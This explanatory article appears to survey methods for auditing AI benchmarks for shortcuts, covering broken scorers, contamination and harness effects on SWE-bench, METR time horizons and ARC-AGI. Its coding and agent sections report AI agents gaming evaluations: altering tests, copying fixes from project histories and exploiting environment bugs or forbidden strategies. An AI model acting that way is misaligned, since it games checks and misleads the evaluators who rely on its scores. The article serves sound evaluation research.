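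Reading a model's wrong solutions can show whether it solved the original problem instead of the edited one. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. A harder version adds a speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit between the other two, so the answer becomes 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the harder version wrong in ten of 20 attempts. In about three of those ten, it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

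Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to reusing a memorised method or assumption. The rest were ordinary mistakes, such as missing a case or getting the algebra wrong. The team judged only 20 errors per model, so the true figure for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%. An easier check is to count how often a wrong answer to the edited problem is the right answer to the original. If the new problem were merely hard for the model, there would be little reason to expect that particular answer.

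### When only the wording matters

Every edit also changes the wording, and models can react to that alone. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested open models from 2024 with ten versions of the instructions. Even without the worst version, accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model. Changing the position of the correct option changed accuracy by 4 to 13.5 points. Llama 3.1 405B led Llama 3.1 70B by one point with one order of the options and by 12 points with another.

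A model can change many of its answers between runs while its score stays about the same. When Nalbandyan and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B five times, changing only the random seed, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 2.3 points, but it gave the same answer all five times on just 38% of the questions. A single changed answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change, and a tester should run both the original and the edited question several times.

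Newer models can be fragile too. In tests of 100 runs, GPT-5.2 went from always answering one CLADDER question correctly to almost always getting it wrong when Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working". They take this as a sign of shortcuts, but instability explains it equally well unless the word also predicts the answer in other questions. GPT-5.2 gets 99% of this question type right with reasoning switched on and 75% without it.

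To estimate how much of a drop in a model's score comes from a cue, a tester can add two controls, a harmless rewording and a human baseline. Suppose a model scores 90% on the original items, 87% after a harmless rewording and 70% after edits of similar size that reverse the cue. People score 95% on the originals and 93% on the reversed items. Rewording then accounts for about 3 points of the model's 20-point drop and extra difficulty for about 2, which leaves roughly 15 for the cue. This split is approximate because models may struggle with changes that people hardly notice.

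## Auditing coding, agent and puzzle benchmarks

In a coding or agent benchmark, a program called the scorer checks the result of a model's work, such as an edited file or a booked flight. A shortcut here is an unintended way to pass this check. The evidence for it is in the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did during the run.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a trustworthy score. (This is a different group from the makers of the Benchmark Health Index.)

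- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the makers want to test.
- Outcome validity: the scorer reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and how benchmark makers report results. When ten popular benchmarks were checked against it, seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting.

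### How to audit a scorer

An audit along these lines has six steps:

1. Check that the tests accept all correct solutions. Run the official solution, then several correct ones that engineers wrote without seeing it.
2. Check that the tests accept only correct solutions. Submit wrong and incomplete ones and see whether any pass.
3. Run trivial agents: one that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that lists every possible answer. Their scores are the benchmark's real chance level.
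4. Read transcripts of successes as well as failures, starting with the surprising ones. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible. If they succeed only on the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.
5. Rescore the run with unintended solutions excluded, or remove the loophole and run the model again.
6. Report the original and corrected scores, along with the rule for deciding which solutions were unintended.

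Running a trivial agent takes little effort and can expose flaws in a benchmark's scoring. τ-bench tests how well an agent serves airline and shop customers. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the scorer counts them as solved if the agent leaves the records unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The GPT-4o agent may still have solved some of the possible tasks, so it would be better to report scores on possible and impossible tasks separately.

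Zhu and colleagues found errors in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline section | Doing nothing counts as solving an impossible task | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents can alter the tests | 100% is possible without solving anything |
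| OSWorld (using a computer), web browser section | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low |

SWE-Lancer's high rank on the Benchmark Health Index shows how little an index based on scores can reveal about the scorer.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws. In trial runs, agents succeeded at one type of attack so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found an unintended opening in the test environment, and success rates fell by 10% after they closed it.

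### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the problem without breaking anything else. Some of the original descriptions were vague and some tests were too specific, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. The resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

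By February 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand details that the description doesn't mention. One test looks for a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
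- In 18.8%, the tests check for extra features. One description covers a single problem, while its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If a model could pass them only with inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. The slowdown may therefore reflect flaws in the tests more than limits in the models. Since OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, the audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

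OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentions that a later version of the software introduced it. The model could have learned this from the software's public release notes, so this doesn't prove that it had seen the benchmark. More direct evidence of contamination was that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

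SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's contamination tests found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter examined the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests were too strict and some descriptions left out requirements. Other descriptions were misleading, and some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

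The best score is too high for all the broken tasks to be impossible. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 solved tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks are sound, depending on whose count is right, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but they were the main fault in only 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. On the rest, the model may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered them or looked them up. Transcripts from these passes are a good place to start looking for shortcuts.

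The 16.4% and 30% estimates don't show that SWE-bench Pro has nearly twice as many faults as SWE-bench Verified, because the audits selected tasks differently. For Verified, engineers reviewed tasks that one model often failed, while for Pro a filter screened the whole public set. The 30% estimate could also be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the full set, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That audit seems to have looked only for tasks that wrongly fail a model, so its lower figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's 30%.

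### Rescoring runs that contain unintended solutions

Even a sound task can give a misleading result if the model finds the answer instead of working it out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Hyrax (2026), a company blog, gives a second-hand account of an attempt to measure the effect. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, reportedly found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to the histories and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Marking the retrieved fixes as failures, without rerunning the model, would have lowered the score to about 32%. The two corrections differ so much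 because, in the rerun, the model solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

The treatment of cheating had an even larger effect when the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

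| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have done the task properly |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model could have done the task properly |

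METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for measuring a long time horizon. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Even 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate only if METR caught most of the cheating.

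METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion doesn't rest on the time horizon. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

METR also suspects that the wording of the prompt and the task affects how often models cheat. A fair comparison should therefore give both models the same instructions and state clearly what is forbidden. Rerunning the model with the loopholes closed would be the most informative correction, but someone would have to repair each environment.

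### A planted cue for using a tool

A model can also learn a shortcut for a single step that doesn't affect the final answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) by planting a cue in training data. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions using two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. Every factual question carried an irrelevant tag, such as a made-up web index reference.

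The experimenters then gave the model mathematics questions with and without the tag. On GSM8K, the trained model searched the web on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it. Its accuracy was about the same in both cases, at 83.0% and 84.4%. A benchmark that scored only the final answer would have missed the shortcut, whereas counting searches in the transcripts revealed it. (With another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 81.6%.)

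Not every cue had this effect. Attaching Python-related tags to the mathematics questions in training did not make the model use Python much more often on factual questions. The model had improved at the factual questions during training but not at the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only after a model has learned to use the tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points when they attached the Python tags to the factual questions.

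The effect also depended on how often the formatting cue accompanied factual questions. At 80% or more, the cue raised unnecessary searches by 8 to 22 points, but at 70% it had no effect. Adding a penalty for tool calls that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the shortcut without reducing accuracy.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create such a shortcut. The explanation of when this happens is less certain, because Yang and colleagues tested one small model with two kinds of task and trained it once per setting. The apparent threshold between 70% and 80% might move or disappear if they repeated the training.

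### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have tried to stay ahead of shortcuts by redesigning the benchmark twice. (It has no connection with the school science test called ARC.)

| Version | What the solver does | Route that the makers wanted to close |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid | Recalling patterns from a large training set |
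| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Does the same with rules that have several steps | Searching through huge numbers of possible rules |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal | Training on masses of similar puzzles |

Every task in ARC-AGI-1 was different, so memorising solutions was little help. But brute-force search worked on many of them. The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 49% of those tasks were solved by at least one team, mostly with brute-force search, so nearly half of the benchmark may have been vulnerable to computing power alone. The second version kept the grids but made the rules more complex. A typical task takes people about 300 seconds, up from 30 in the first version.

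Reasoning models opened up another route to high scores. Someone can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms are right and train the model on them. The private tasks then no longer require much adaptation. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes this happened with both earlier versions of the benchmark, whether or not developers intended it. Its main example is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test represents colours as numbers without explaining which number means which colour, yet the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This shows that the model had seen material about the benchmark, but not how much that raised its score.

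ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with games and compares how many actions a player needs with how many people need. Its makers took several precautions against shortcuts. They ran random players for up to a million steps to check that they couldn't beat any level after the introductory one by luck. They also tested whether one short program could solve two different games, which would suggest the games were too alike.

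In March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how it was tested.

### What 62.7% and 99.9% measure

The two scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and a test. With the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, the model decides which visible notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

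| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The large gap shows that Astra's result depends heavily on how it can store what it has learned. The adapter gives no hints about the games, so the gap doesn't show that the higher score is a cheat. The lower score reflects how well a model takes notes as well as how well it solves puzzles. The table doesn't separate the effect of preserving private reasoning from the effect of summarising the conversation.

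OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its argument that a test should resemble how people use the model is reasonable. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies and now reports both.

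The harness matters most when someone compares two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, and many reports compare this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol that a change of harness can't explain.

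Neither score shows whether Astra had trained on many similar games. Success on games that aren't public is evidence against memorised solutions, but the makers' account of the earlier versions shows why it isn't conclusive.

Using the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but this baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The benchmark also doesn't count reasoning as an action, so a model can plan at length between moves without losing points. ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", meaning a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person.

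### Comparing answers with the rules behind them

A tester can ask the model to state the rule it used on a grid puzzle. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about ideas such as "inside" and "above". They sorted the rules into those that expressed the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way and those that didn't fit the examples.

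In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties using the numbers that stand for colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and the model's answer for the new grid was wrong.

Similar scores on these puzzles can come from different ways of solving them. When the models received the grids as text and could use Python, o3 got 75.6% of the answers right, compared with 73.0% for people. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 7% of people's.

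The difference between models and people may be smaller than it looks. About 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended rule, and another 19% or so came with a rule the researchers couldn't classify. If all of those unclassified rules were unintended, the human share would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the 7% figure is clearly uncertain. People also saw coloured pictures instead of numbers, so they couldn't exploit the numbers that stand for colours.

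When the models saw images, their scores instead understated how often they had understood the puzzles. For example, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

A model's stated rule may not be what produced its answer, although Beger and colleagues found that the two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. The rules also varied between runs. When they ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases.

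Testing the same rule on more grids avoids the need to judge explanations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either knew the full rule or failed completely, the two percentages would be the same. Some of the correct grids probably came from rules that work only part of the time. Careless mistakes can also cause a gap, since a model that knows every rule but errs on one grid in ten would get all ten right on only 35% of the puzzles.
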